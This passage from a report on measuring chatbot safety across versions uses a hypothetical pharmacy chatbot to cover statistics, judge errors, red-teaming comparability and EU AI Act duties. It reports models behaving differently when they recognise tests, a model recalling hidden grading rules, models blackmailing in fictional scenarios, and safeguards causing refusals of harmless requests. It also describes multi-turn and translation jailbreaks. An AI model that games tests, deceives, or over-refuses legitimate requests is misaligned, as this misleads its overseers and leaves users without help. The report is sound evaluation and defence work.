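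MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark has this structure, since every tactic rewrites the same seed prompts. Adding tactics produces thousands more results but no new seed prompts. One remedy is to recalculate the result many times, each time from a random selection of seed prompts with all their rewrites, and see how much it varies. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles comparisons with paired questions and repeated answers, using statistical methods that are decades old.

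### How many prompts a test needs

Miller gives a formula for planning a test. For a paired test with one answer per prompt, it becomes:

prompts needed = 7.85 × (share of prompts that change − fall²) ÷ fall²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The table assumes that the old version violates the rule on 12% of prompts and that 7% of prompts change result, as in the example.

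| True fall | Prompts needed, paired | Prompts needed for each version, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 210 | 540 |
| 3 points | 600 | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| 1 point | 5,500 | 16,000 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

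Improvement on a single hazard is harder to detect because each hazard has only some of the prompts. For a result to be significant at the usual 5% level on the coin-toss test, at least six prompts have to change, all in the same direction. The old chatbot failed only three of the chain's 100 original questions on urgent symptoms, so no change could have produced a statistically significant improvement on those questions. To measure improvement on a rare but dangerous hazard, the chain needs many more prompts or much harder ones.

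Testing many hazards at once makes false alarms more likely. If a company tests 12 hazards separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it still has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. To reduce that risk, it can name one main comparison in advance, or divide the 5% by 12 so that each hazard requires stronger evidence. The stricter threshold suits claims of improvement, but it would make the company miss more real regressions if applied to them too, so a worrying result on any hazard should at least lead to more testing.

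A company also can't claim that nothing got worse just because the difference wasn't statistically significant. The third version of the chatbot refused 8 of 200 harmless requests, up from 6 for the first version. Treated as separate samples, these results are consistent with anything from a 2.6-point fall in refusals to a 4.6-point rise. To show that refusals haven't risen meaningfully, the chain should choose a margin beforehand, such as 2 points, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall below that margin.

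### What zero failures leaves open

If a system's true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1,000. At p = 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. A perfect score on 1,000 prompts therefore allows a true rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If customers ask 100,000 such questions a year, that rate would produce about 300 unsafe answers.

FAR.AI used the same reasoning for its lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak. Medical researchers call it the rule of three. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to the judge that checks a chatbot's responses. If the judge misses one violation in six, the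 limit for 1,000 clean results rises from 0.3% to 0.36%.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. The third version gave no unsafe answers to 100 questions about urgent symptoms, but its true rate on such questions could still be as high as 3%, the first version's measured rate. The evidence is weaker when prompts are related. If 1,000 clean results came from 50 questions, each worded 20 ways, and the wordings of a question nearly always passed or failed together, the limit would be close to 6%.

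Similar uncertainty affects pass marks. A version that just meets the chain's limit of 8 violations in 400 could have a true rate of nearly 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, the chain could allow at most 3 violations. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) extends this kind of test to imperfect judges, using a small set of human labels to adjust the cutoff.

### These prompts or similar ones

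The right interval also depends on what the company wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

The chain's new instruction removed all three violations from its 100 questions about urgent symptoms, with or without the new filter. This is good evidence that the instruction fixed those three questions, but weak evidence about other ways a customer might describe an emergency. The interval of 1.4 to 4.6 points from the 1,000 prompts estimates the expected fall on similar prompts. An interval for only those 1,000 prompts would be narrower, because it would include only the randomness in the answers.

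Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of science, reasoning and multilingual knowledge. They compared ordinary averages with generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which estimate the ability of every system and the difficulty of every question together. In its simplest form, a GLMM says that if p is the chance of a correct answer, then:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

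The GLMM treats the question difficulties as "random effects", that is, as a sample from a wider range of possible questions. It can then use the results from all 22 systems to distinguish a weak system from a hard question. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, GLMMs and averages gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the GLMMs' intervals were narrower.

GLMMs also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their results on the table task varied more between questions but were more consistent when the same question was repeated.

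The same split would be useful for safety. One chatbot might always fail the same 90 prompts in 1,000, while another fails occasionally on several hundred. Both would have a violation rate of 9%, but engineers can examine and repair the first chatbot's failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents and recommends running each task several times and publishing the variation for each task. The Princeton researchers used five runs.

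GLMMs need more assumptions than averages do, though evaluators can check some of them. They may also help less on safety tests than on the benchmarks Keller and colleagues used. If a system passes 98% of prompts, most prompts give identical results, which show little about which prompts are harder. The chain can get most of what it needs from pairing and repeated answers.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

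None of these intervals accounts for a judge that is consistently wrong. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that uncertainty from the choice of judge doesn't shrink as a test gets longer. A very long test can therefore produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

MLCommons reported that the judge in its draft jailbreak benchmark missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Goel and colleagues measured these rates on 921 items with known labels, after rewriting the items with every attack tactic. The judge was the best of five candidates. Another candidate wrongly flagged only 1.3% of safe responses but missed 84.8% of violating ones.

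If the true violation rate is t, the judge flags 82.9% of the violating responses and 29.7% of the rest:

observed rate = 0.829 × t + 0.297 × (1 − t) = 0.297 + 0.532 × t

A perfectly safe system would appear to violate the policy 29.7% of the time. If a developer halved the true violation rate from 20% to 10%, the observed rate would fall by only about an eighth, from about 40% to 35%.

Turning the formula round gives a correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges:

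true rate = (observed rate − 0.297) ÷ 0.532

In the October 2025 results, the judge flagged an average of 39.9% of responses under attack. The corrected rate is (0.399 − 0.297) ÷ 0.532, or about 19%. On plain prompts the judge flagged 20.1%, and the same correction gives (0.201 − 0.297) ÷ 0.532, or −18%, which is impossible.

The judge's error rates, including the 29.7% of safe responses it wrongly flagged, came from attacked prompts and don't apply to plain ones. It flagged only 20.1% of all plain responses, so it can't have flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. Even under attack, 29.7% must be an average over very different tactics, because the weakest tactic barely changed the observed rate. That would have been impossible if the judge had flagged 29.7% of safe responses to that tactic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also notes that judges become less reliable on jailbreaks or responses from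 a different model.

This matters for the Resilience Gap, the difference between the two runs. The next table shows how the corrected gap depends on the judge's unknown false-alarm rate on plain prompts, assuming the judge missed 17.1% of violations in both runs.

| Safe plain responses wrongly flagged | Corrected violation rate, plain | Corrected rate under attack | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
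| 5% | 19% | 19% | About 0 points |
| 10% | 14% | 19% | 5 points |
| 15% | 8% | 19% | 12 points |
| 20% | 0% | 19% | 19 points |

The published gap was 19.8 points. The attacks probably worked, since most tactics made at least one system more than 30 points less safe, but the published figures aren't enough to determine the size of the average effect. Using the same judge for both runs keeps the procedure consistent but doesn't guarantee that the judge's errors cancel out.

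The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the test responses as on the labelled ones.
- The human labels are right.
- The labelled set is large enough to measure the error rates accurately. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval. In one of their examples, an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test prompts.
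- When comparing two versions, the error rates are the same for both, or the evaluator has measured them separately.

Whether the new version improved can depend on the last assumption. Suppose the judge behind the chain's results misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of safe answers from both versions. The corrected rates are 9.3% and 5.8%, a fall of 3.5 points. But if the new version writes in a clearer style and the judge wrongly flags only 1% of its safe answers, its corrected rate is 9.0%, and nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the judge making fewer errors on the new version.

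Errors like this can reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where the better model led by 4.8 points. One judge's raw labels put the better model 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Correcting with separate human labels for each model restored the right order but exaggerated the lead. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking whichever correction gives the most favourable answer.

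Separate labels for each version can be expensive. If the chain estimated its judge's false alarms from 300 random answers per version, chance errors in those estimates alone would add about 3.5 points of uncertainty either way, as much as the fall itself. Because violations are rare, people could instead check all 210 flagged answers, which removes the false alarms, and then check a random sample of the rest for missed violations.

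### The minimum statistics for a before-and-after claim

| What to state | How the pharmacy chain might state it |
|---|---|
| Size of the test | 1,000 prompts about separate situations, one answer each, at the temperature customers use |
| Violations | 120 before, 90 after |
| Changes by prompt | 50 fixed and 20 newly broken, with a pharmacist's description of the 20 |
| Size of the fall | 3.0 points; 95% interval 1.4 to 4.6, paired by prompt |
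| What the interval covers | The choice of prompts and randomness in the answers, but not the judge's errors |
| Ordinary noise | Two runs of the old version disagreed on 46 prompts |
| Number of comparisons | The total, chosen in advance as the main result, and four hazards |
| Judge's errors | Rates of missed violations and false alarms for each version, with the number of human labels |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Counts for both versions and an interval for the change |
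| Any count of zero | The upper limit on the true rate |

If a company publishes only one thing besides its two rates, it should be the numbers of prompts fixed and newly broken. Anyone can calculate the paired interval from those counts and the size of the test.

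## When a better score does not mean a safer system

A chatbot's score can improve greatly while the chatbot stays just as dangerous. Suppose the pharmacy chain's red team reached 30 of 50 forbidden goals in March and 10 of 50 in September, and the chain announces that attacks on its chatbot now succeed a third as often. The drop is much too large to be chance, but whether the chatbot improved depends on how the team ran the two tests.

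### When two attack success rates are comparable

*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argued that people generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. The latest version of the argument, from January 2026, is less sweeping and gives two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful.

Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than an old treatment's three-year rate, that does not show the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. To define what a rate estimates, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information.

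Measurement validity means that each test accurately measures what it is meant to measure. The test's prompts have to represent the attackers' goals, and its judge has to apply the intended definition of success.

The pharmacy's claim fails both conditions.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 50 about prescription medicines | 30 about prescription medicines, 20 about supplements |
| Attempts allowed per goal | 20 | 5 |
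| Attackers | Two specialists inventing new attacks | Two pharmacists reusing the March attacks |
| Definition of success | The answer names a forbidden dose | The answer names a dose and explains how to take it |
| Judge | A pharmacist | A language model that nobody has checked |

The cut in attempts could explain the whole fall. If each attempt at each goal has a 4.5% chance of success, attackers reach 60% of goals within 20 attempts and 21% within 5. The other differences could have pushed the rate either way, and nobody can work out afterwards by how much. To find out, the chain would have to run the March version again under September's conditions, as in the four-part retest.

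Even repeating a test exactly doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because the developer may have trained the new version on that test. Exact repetition also isn't always necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a system used in Canada, where testers need different prompts in English and French but can apply one definition of toxic speech to both.

These choices can reverse a result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack, which translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed were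 just translations of the request back into English.

The effort allowed for each attack also affected which one scored higher. An attack that rewrites requests beat one that hides them in layers of fiction by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses per goal and the fiction attack only one. With five responses each, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the response limit may not explain the entire reversal. Two of the models date from 2023, so the study is better evidence about measurement than about current systems.

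Shared benchmarks only partly solve the problem. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that using the same prompts and judge doesn't equalise effort, since many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models, pairing the prompts from each of five safety benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five. The scoring methods caused more variation than the prompts. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, so changing benchmarks is riskier for those subjects.

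Some test prompts don't ask for anything the policy prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from an earlier study against OpenAI's usage policy. Only one asked for something that clearly broke the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that refused all ten would get a perfect score partly by refusing legitimate questions.

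A company comparing two versions of its own system can avoid most of these problems, because it controls the goals, attackers, budget and judge. It is less able to avoid problems that arise when the test, or the response to it, has shaped the new version.

### Training on the known attacks

Engineers who see the red team's attacks can block those attacks without fixing the weakness behind them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, which classify requests as safe or harmful before a chatbot sees them. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of prompts created for the study. All ten models did worse on the new prompts.

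One explanation is overfitting to public attacks. Another is that many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as academic research or corporate work, which may be harder to spot. Testing new prompts written in the old style would have helped separate the two. The smallest drop was 6.5 points. Young proposes judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, but on its own, the size of the drop has the same flaw as the Resilience Gap, since a guard that misses most attacks in both sets can still show a small drop.

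Overfitting isn't inevitable. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected components inside a model. After training on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training raised this only to 96.58%. However, an unfamiliar family of existing attacks is easier to stop than attacks designed against that particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

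To check for overfitting, the pharmacy's red team could show the engineers only half of its attack methods. Suppose success with the methods they saw falls from 40% to 4%, while success with the withheld methods falls from 40% to 30%. The ten-point fall for the withheld methods is the better guide to how the chatbot will handle new attacks. The team has to withhold whole methods, not just individual prompts, because engineers who have seen nine prompts that claim to come from a nurse will find little new in a tenth.

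### Test items that leak into training

A model can learn a test through contamination without anyone intending it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually direct check for this on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its reference answer when neither was in the input.

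Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of them. The researchers then rescored 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5 points. The adjusted score is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

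The 20 benchmarks measure ability, so the results don't show how often safety tests leak, but a safety test could easily leak too. A model trained on a public list of harmful prompts with approved refusals could learn to refuse those prompts and still answer new ones about the same subject.

A clean result from a leak detector is weak evidence that the test questions haven't leaked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a finding limited by the method and by the tester's access to the training data. A model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, and a test that is clean today may appear in the next set of web pages collected for training. Writing new questions after the new version's training has ended, and running them on both versions, gives better protection. The pharmacy sends its private questions to its supplier every time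 it runs the test, so it also has to check whether the supplier's terms allow training on customers' data. If they do, the questions may not stay private.

### Refusing more of everything

If the pharmacy chain installed a filter that blocked three answers in ten at random, violations would fall from 20 to about 14 in 400, and refusals of harmless requests would rise from 6 to about 64 in 200. The chain could report a 30% improvement even though the filter blocks safe answers as often as dangerous ones.

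Real safeguards are more selective than that, but some also make models refuse harmless requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a general safety instruction led Qwen3-VL to refuse 40.3% of harmless requests on an over-refusal test, without making it reliably robust to harmful ones. The same instruction barely changed a second model's refusals. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models across dozens of benchmarks and found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

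*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found no such relationship across its 72 models, but it did find one within families of related models. Among models with consistently few violations, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. The within-family result matters more for before-and-after claims, which nearly always compare two models from the same family.

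Some scoring formulas reward this behaviour. In R-Judge, a 2024 benchmark, a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model identifies).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this F1 is higher than that of five of the 21 models they tested. Averaging the program's accuracy on safe records (0) and on unsafe records (1) gives 0.5, no better than guessing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) similarly analyses harmful compliance and over-refusal together in chatbots.

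### Safety scores that track capability

A model can do better on a safety test because it has become better at reasoning. One question in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

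Greater ability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2, a much older model, simply because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon. Wang and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that those with more general knowledge tended to blackmail people or leak information more often in fictional scenarios.

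A model can therefore score as safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm, another benchmark in that study, measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. Its main score doesn't separate an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B got the safest score of 18 models on AgentHarm, and it had the second-lowest score on a test of science knowledge. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of safe records as safe. But lack of ability can't explain the whole ranking, because Mixtral-8x22B scored only slightly higher on the science test and tied for the least safe score on AgentHarm.

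The pharmacy chain is most exposed to this problem when its supplier replaces the underlying model. A smaller, cheaper model might give fewer forbidden doses because it contains less drug information, and the chain might credit its own instructions for the improvement. The chain can check by asking the chatbot for facts it is allowed to give, such as the ingredients of a cough syrup. If accuracy on those also falls, at least some of the improvement may be due to missing information. A comparison is much more reliable when only the instructions change, because the underlying model stays the same.

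### Single messages and long conversations

Many benchmarks send one message and score one reply, but an attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase, change the subject or build up to the request gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-message tests with tests that continue over several messages, using 15 closed models that were current in early 2026. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and benefits when buyers worry about such attacks.

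Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.2% of the time with single messages and 11.2% over several turns. For GPT-5.4 the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.4%. For Amazon's three Nova models it fell instead, by almost 35 points in one case. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for 8 of the 15 models, so a buyer can't estimate one by adding a fixed amount to the other. Results also depended on settings. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the rate over several turns was 45 points lower with reasoning mode switched on.

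Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of finished products. Their 6,986 multi-turn attacks also came from only 1,456 conversations, fewer than 100 per model, so the rates are less precise than they would be if each attack had come from a separate conversation.

Evidence from outside Cisco supports the general finding. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single prompts with conversations that pursued the same harmful goals, and the conversations exposed more failures. Longer conversations succeeded more often, but they also give the attacker more chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to retry, or a larger search budget.

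To tell the effect of repeated tries from the effect of conversation, the pharmacy could give attackers ten messages per goal and have them send these in two ways, as ten separate chats and as one ten-message chat. If both approaches succeed equally often, the number of tries probably matters more than the conversation. Running both tests on the old and new versions would show whether a change that blocks the opening request still works when the customer replies, "My doctor has already agreed to this."

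### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models have become more likely to distinguish between the two. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

A change in how often a system recognises tests can then look like a change in safety. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of the questions it recognises as tests and to 6% of all others. If it recognises 60% of the test questions, its measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6%, or 3%. If the next version recognises 90%, the rate falls to 1.5%. The chain would report that it had halved unsafe answers, though customers would still get them 6% of the time.

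*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a narrower kind of recognition, in which a model recalls one particular test. In 23% of its attempts at a set of computing tasks, Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, which its predecessor never did. When researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. Changing a familiar test can reveal that a model remembers it, but can't show whether the model behaves differently in tests generally than it does outside them.

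Test questions that resemble real use are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI's replay of real ChatGPT conversations for GPT-5.6 has this advantage, and the pharmacy could do something similar with customers' questions after removing personal details. It could also compare its test results with a sample of the chatbot's answers to customers. If unsafe answers halve in the tests but not in the sample, the chatbot may be recognising the tests, or the mix of test questions may be unrealistic. Either would be a reason not to publish the claim.

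### Whether red teaming can provide assurance

Some critics doubt that red teaming can show a system to be safe, even when testers avoid all these mistakes. Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that treating it as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". They reviewed six exercises from the early years of chatbots. Testers found harmful behaviour in all six, yet no company decided against releasing its model. There were no standards for reporting improvements, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues also doubt that an internal team would ever recommend blocking a release, because doing so would conflict with its interests.

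CSET made a broader objection in 2025, arguing that red teaming of language models, as then practised, could not provide concrete assurances of safety or quantifiable results about risk. Red teaming gives a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, which readers often mistake for a guarantee.

The critics are right that red teaming offers no guarantee, but they don't conclude that companies should stop. Feffer and colleagues call existing evaluations "necessary but perhaps insufficient tests of safety", and note that red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. CSET recommends repeating exercises regularly to track changes, and suggests measuring how much a tester has to alter a prompt to get past each version's guardrails. Later work has partly answered the complaint about numbers. FAR.AI, for example, has estimated the cost of finding a universal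 jailbreak, though its estimates apply only to a defined pool of attacks.

Repeated, documented tests can support a narrower claim than "our chatbot is safe". The pharmacy could replace its announcement with this one: "In September, the same two testers attacked the March and September versions, alternating between them. They had 50 goals and up to 20 attempts at each goal. They reached 31 goals on the March version and 19 on the September version. A pharmacist judged the answers without knowing which version had produced them."

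Another team could repeat that test and dispute the result. If new testers with new attacks found a similar fall three months later, luck and overfitting would become less likely explanations. The evidence would be good enough to choose the September version over the March one. It would not justify letting the chatbot discuss medicines at all, since two testers still got forbidden answers for 19 of their 50 goals.

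## What has to be reported, and to whom

The pharmacy chain now has a defensible claim about its September version, but its readers need different amounts of evidence. An auditor who wants to check the result needs every prompt and answer. A regulator needs enough to decide whether a company has met its legal duties, and most customers won't read more than a page. The chain can't publish everything, because that would expose its held-out prompts and the attacks that succeeded.

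### Records for auditors

MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark comes with a minimum set of seven records, which Goel and colleagues compiled for organisations that use the benchmark under ISO/IEC 42001. The pharmacy's versions in the right-hand column are invented.

| Record | What the pharmacy chain would keep |
|---|---|
| Benchmark manifest: seeds, judge's configuration, scoring and grade bands | The prompts, the judge's instructions, the medical-advice rule and the pass marks, each with a version number |
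| System information: processors, memory, drivers and software versions | The supplier's model version and the chatbot's settings |
| Run log and hashes: prompts, responses, times, model version and attack configuration | The full text of every answer from both versions |
| Results for each hazard, with the Resilience Gap | Violations for each of the four hazards, on plain and attacked prompts |
| Updated risk assessment, with an excerpt from the impact assessment | A new estimate of how many customers the chatbot harms in a year |
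| Entry in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the chosen controls and the reasons for them | Why the chain changed the instructions and not the filter |
| Minutes of the management review | The decision to release the new version, and who made it |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor can recalculate the hashes to check that nobody altered an answer after seeing the results. But hashes can't show that the log is complete, because the chain could run the test five times and log only the best run. An auditor could look for this by comparing the log with the number of requests on the supplier's bills.

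The run log is the most valuable of the seven for a before-and-after claim, because relabelling depends on it. The set leaves out refusals of harmless requests and the hours human attackers spent, since the benchmark measures neither, but the chain should record both. It should also keep the evidence that its judge agrees with people, as Goel and colleagues separately recommend.

According to Goel and colleagues, the same records support all four functions of NIST's risk framework and can supply evidence for AIUC-1, an emerging standard for AI agents that requires ongoing testing, red teaming and incident response.

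### Article 55 and the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes reporting duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The pharmacy chain is not one of these companies, but its supplier may be.

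Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They therefore have a legal duty to red team their models and keep a record of it, but Article 55 doesn't specify a protocol, a number of attacks or a maximum success rate. A developer that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European harmonised standard must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

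The European Commission reports in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant developers have chosen the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but the commitments in its Safety and Security chapter are much more specific than Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of that chapter.

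A company that signs the Code commits to giving the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The AI Office gets it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report has to include:

- the versions on the market, how their safeguards and risks differ, and the system prompt
- why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, and what would undermine that reasoning
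- all relevant evaluation results, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- every safety measure and its limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

Requiring random samples is good because it stops the company from picking its most flattering answers. But five is a small sample, and if 10% of a model's responses broke the policy, it would include no violations 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more.

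The public may see much less. Signatories commit to publishing a summary of the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken a safeguard. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing the model, in case the AI Office asks for them.

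### How the Code wants developers to test safeguards

Appendix 3 of the Code, on evaluations, requires developers to test whether their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove the safeguards by further training. The more a company relies on a safeguard to make a model's risks acceptable, the more thorough the tests have to be. A company that uses a filter to stop its model from sharing detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses therefore has to test that filter more thoroughly than a company whose model lacks the knowledge. Developers also have to consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken over time.

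The appendix requires three qualities of every evaluation in a full risk assessment.

| Quality | What it means | Ways the Code suggests to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the setting of the test | Large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, keeping test data out of training, hiding from human labellers anything that could bias them |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Describing how the test differs from real use, and varying the test environment |
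| Reproducibility | Other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Outside reproductions, or giving the AI Office the data and code |

These requirements cover most of the problems that can spoil a before-and-after comparison. A developer who trained a new version on the old test would fail on internal validity, and one whose model recognised the test would have trouble showing external validity. But the methods in the right-hand column are examples, so a developer can choose among them, and the Code doesn't set a sample size or confidence level.

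Signatories also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or an early search finds no one suitable. The evaluators need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, follows a standard called AEF-1. It asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will deploy, and for another without safety filters or safety training. To check a before-and-after claim, SecureBio would also need the previous version with its safeguards on.

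### When a change requires a new report

A signatory has to update its Model Report when it has good reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. This could happen because further training has changed the model's behaviour, because people are using it differently, or because better tests have exposed a mistake. If the company is changing the model on purpose, it has to finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a changelog that describes what changed in the report and why.

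These rules are better suited to changes that might make a model more dangerous than to changes meant to make it safer. A developer that adds a filter in response to a red team's findings may not have to update its report if the filter doesn't undermine the existing safety argument. Nobody outside the company would then learn whether the filter worked.

The Code requires developers to compare the model's risks with all safeguards in place to those of the "fully elicited" model, meaning one that evaluators have pushed to show the most it can do. Like a comparison against a baseline without safeguards, this measures the safeguards' combined effect. Developers also have to report how scores compare across model versions, which could include the versions before and after a change but could equally mean two current versions with different tools or filters. The Code contains no safeguard metric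 and doesn't explicitly require a test before and after each change.

The Code's most exact comparison between models is of their capabilities. To treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The developer also must not know of any difference in safeguards that could materially increase the risk, but doesn't have to run the same attack tests on both models to show this.

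### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

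The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a developer's practices with the company, and to use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't enough. Much of the early enforcement may therefore happen out of public view.

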